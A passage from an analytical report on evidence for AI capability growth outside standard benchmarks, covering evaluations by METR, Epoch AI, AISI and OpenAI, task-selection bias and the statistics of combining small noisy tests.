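| OpenAI's internal research tasks | 23% to 46% in seven months | Fast progress |
| METR's evaluation-design task | Below the bar to borderline above it in a year | Progress, rate unknown |
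| METR's fixed research task | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | Fast progress on checkable work |
| AISI's simulated networks | First completion of Cooling Tower | Fast progress on checkable work |
| Epoch AI's staff-work test | Two rounds within a month | Cannot tell |
| METR's philosophical arguments | None | Cannot tell |
| GDPx | None | Cannot tell |

OpenAI's tasks and METR's developer trials provide the strongest support for fast progress outside the usual benchmarks. Both concern software or AI research, so they don't show that progress is equally fast in most other jobs. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about the 2024 speed-up it found in programming and mathematics.

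The way developers choose tasks is also a reason to expect fast growth on benchmarks, even if progress elsewhere is slow. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR wrote that benchmark developers, including METR, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one to two years. If developers guess roughly right, scores will rise quickly on nearly every new benchmark, while tasks that nobody expects models to solve soon remain untested. Epoch AI and OpenAI reduce this bias by using work that people had to do anyway.

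METR's note also gives two examples where the usual measure fails or gives a very low result. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly follow the hours of work required. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Both examples limit how far readers can extend the software trend, though neither provides a growth rate.

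### Small tests from the same organisations

One objection to this evidence is that the tests are small and noisy, and that METR, Epoch AI and AISI built most of them. The noise does make it hard to compare models. Suppose the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points. With five tasks, the 95% interval for the average gap would extend about 19 points either side of the estimate, so a 17-point gap could come from the choice of tasks.

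A noisy test can improve an estimate more than another large one if its errors are unrelated to those of the existing series. If two series each have error variance v and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average has a variance of 0.80v. Adding a third series of the same kind lowers it to 0.73v. Adding a small test with unrelated errors and twice the standard error instead lowers it to 0.67v, if analysts weight each source by its precision. The small test would do as well as the third series even if its standard error were almost three times that of a single series.

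This calculation assumes that the new test estimates the same quantity. Most of the tests here measure how good models are at one date, so they can't improve an estimate of the growth rate until somebody repeats them with the same tasks and standards. METR's pilot is also weaker evidence because METR publishes such notes with less review than its main research.

For two measurements, sharing an organisation matters less than sharing tasks or results. METR's human completion times can't distort its researchers' opinion of an evaluation design, and a faulty benchmark question can't affect Epoch AI's grading of a chart. The organisations can still share habits and interests. Both asked staff who study AI to judge work like their own, and these judges may be unusually demanding or reluctant to see themselves replaced. Epoch AI decided to partly automate its chart-making, which is some evidence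 against reluctance.

Epoch AI and METR have also published results that don't simply confirm their own earlier work. Epoch AI found a large gap between two models that score about equally on its index, and METR found weak performance on judgement in the same update in which it reported rapidly growing time horizons. Outside graders could test for the remaining bias by scoring a sample of the same outputs mixed with human work, without knowing who or what produced each one.
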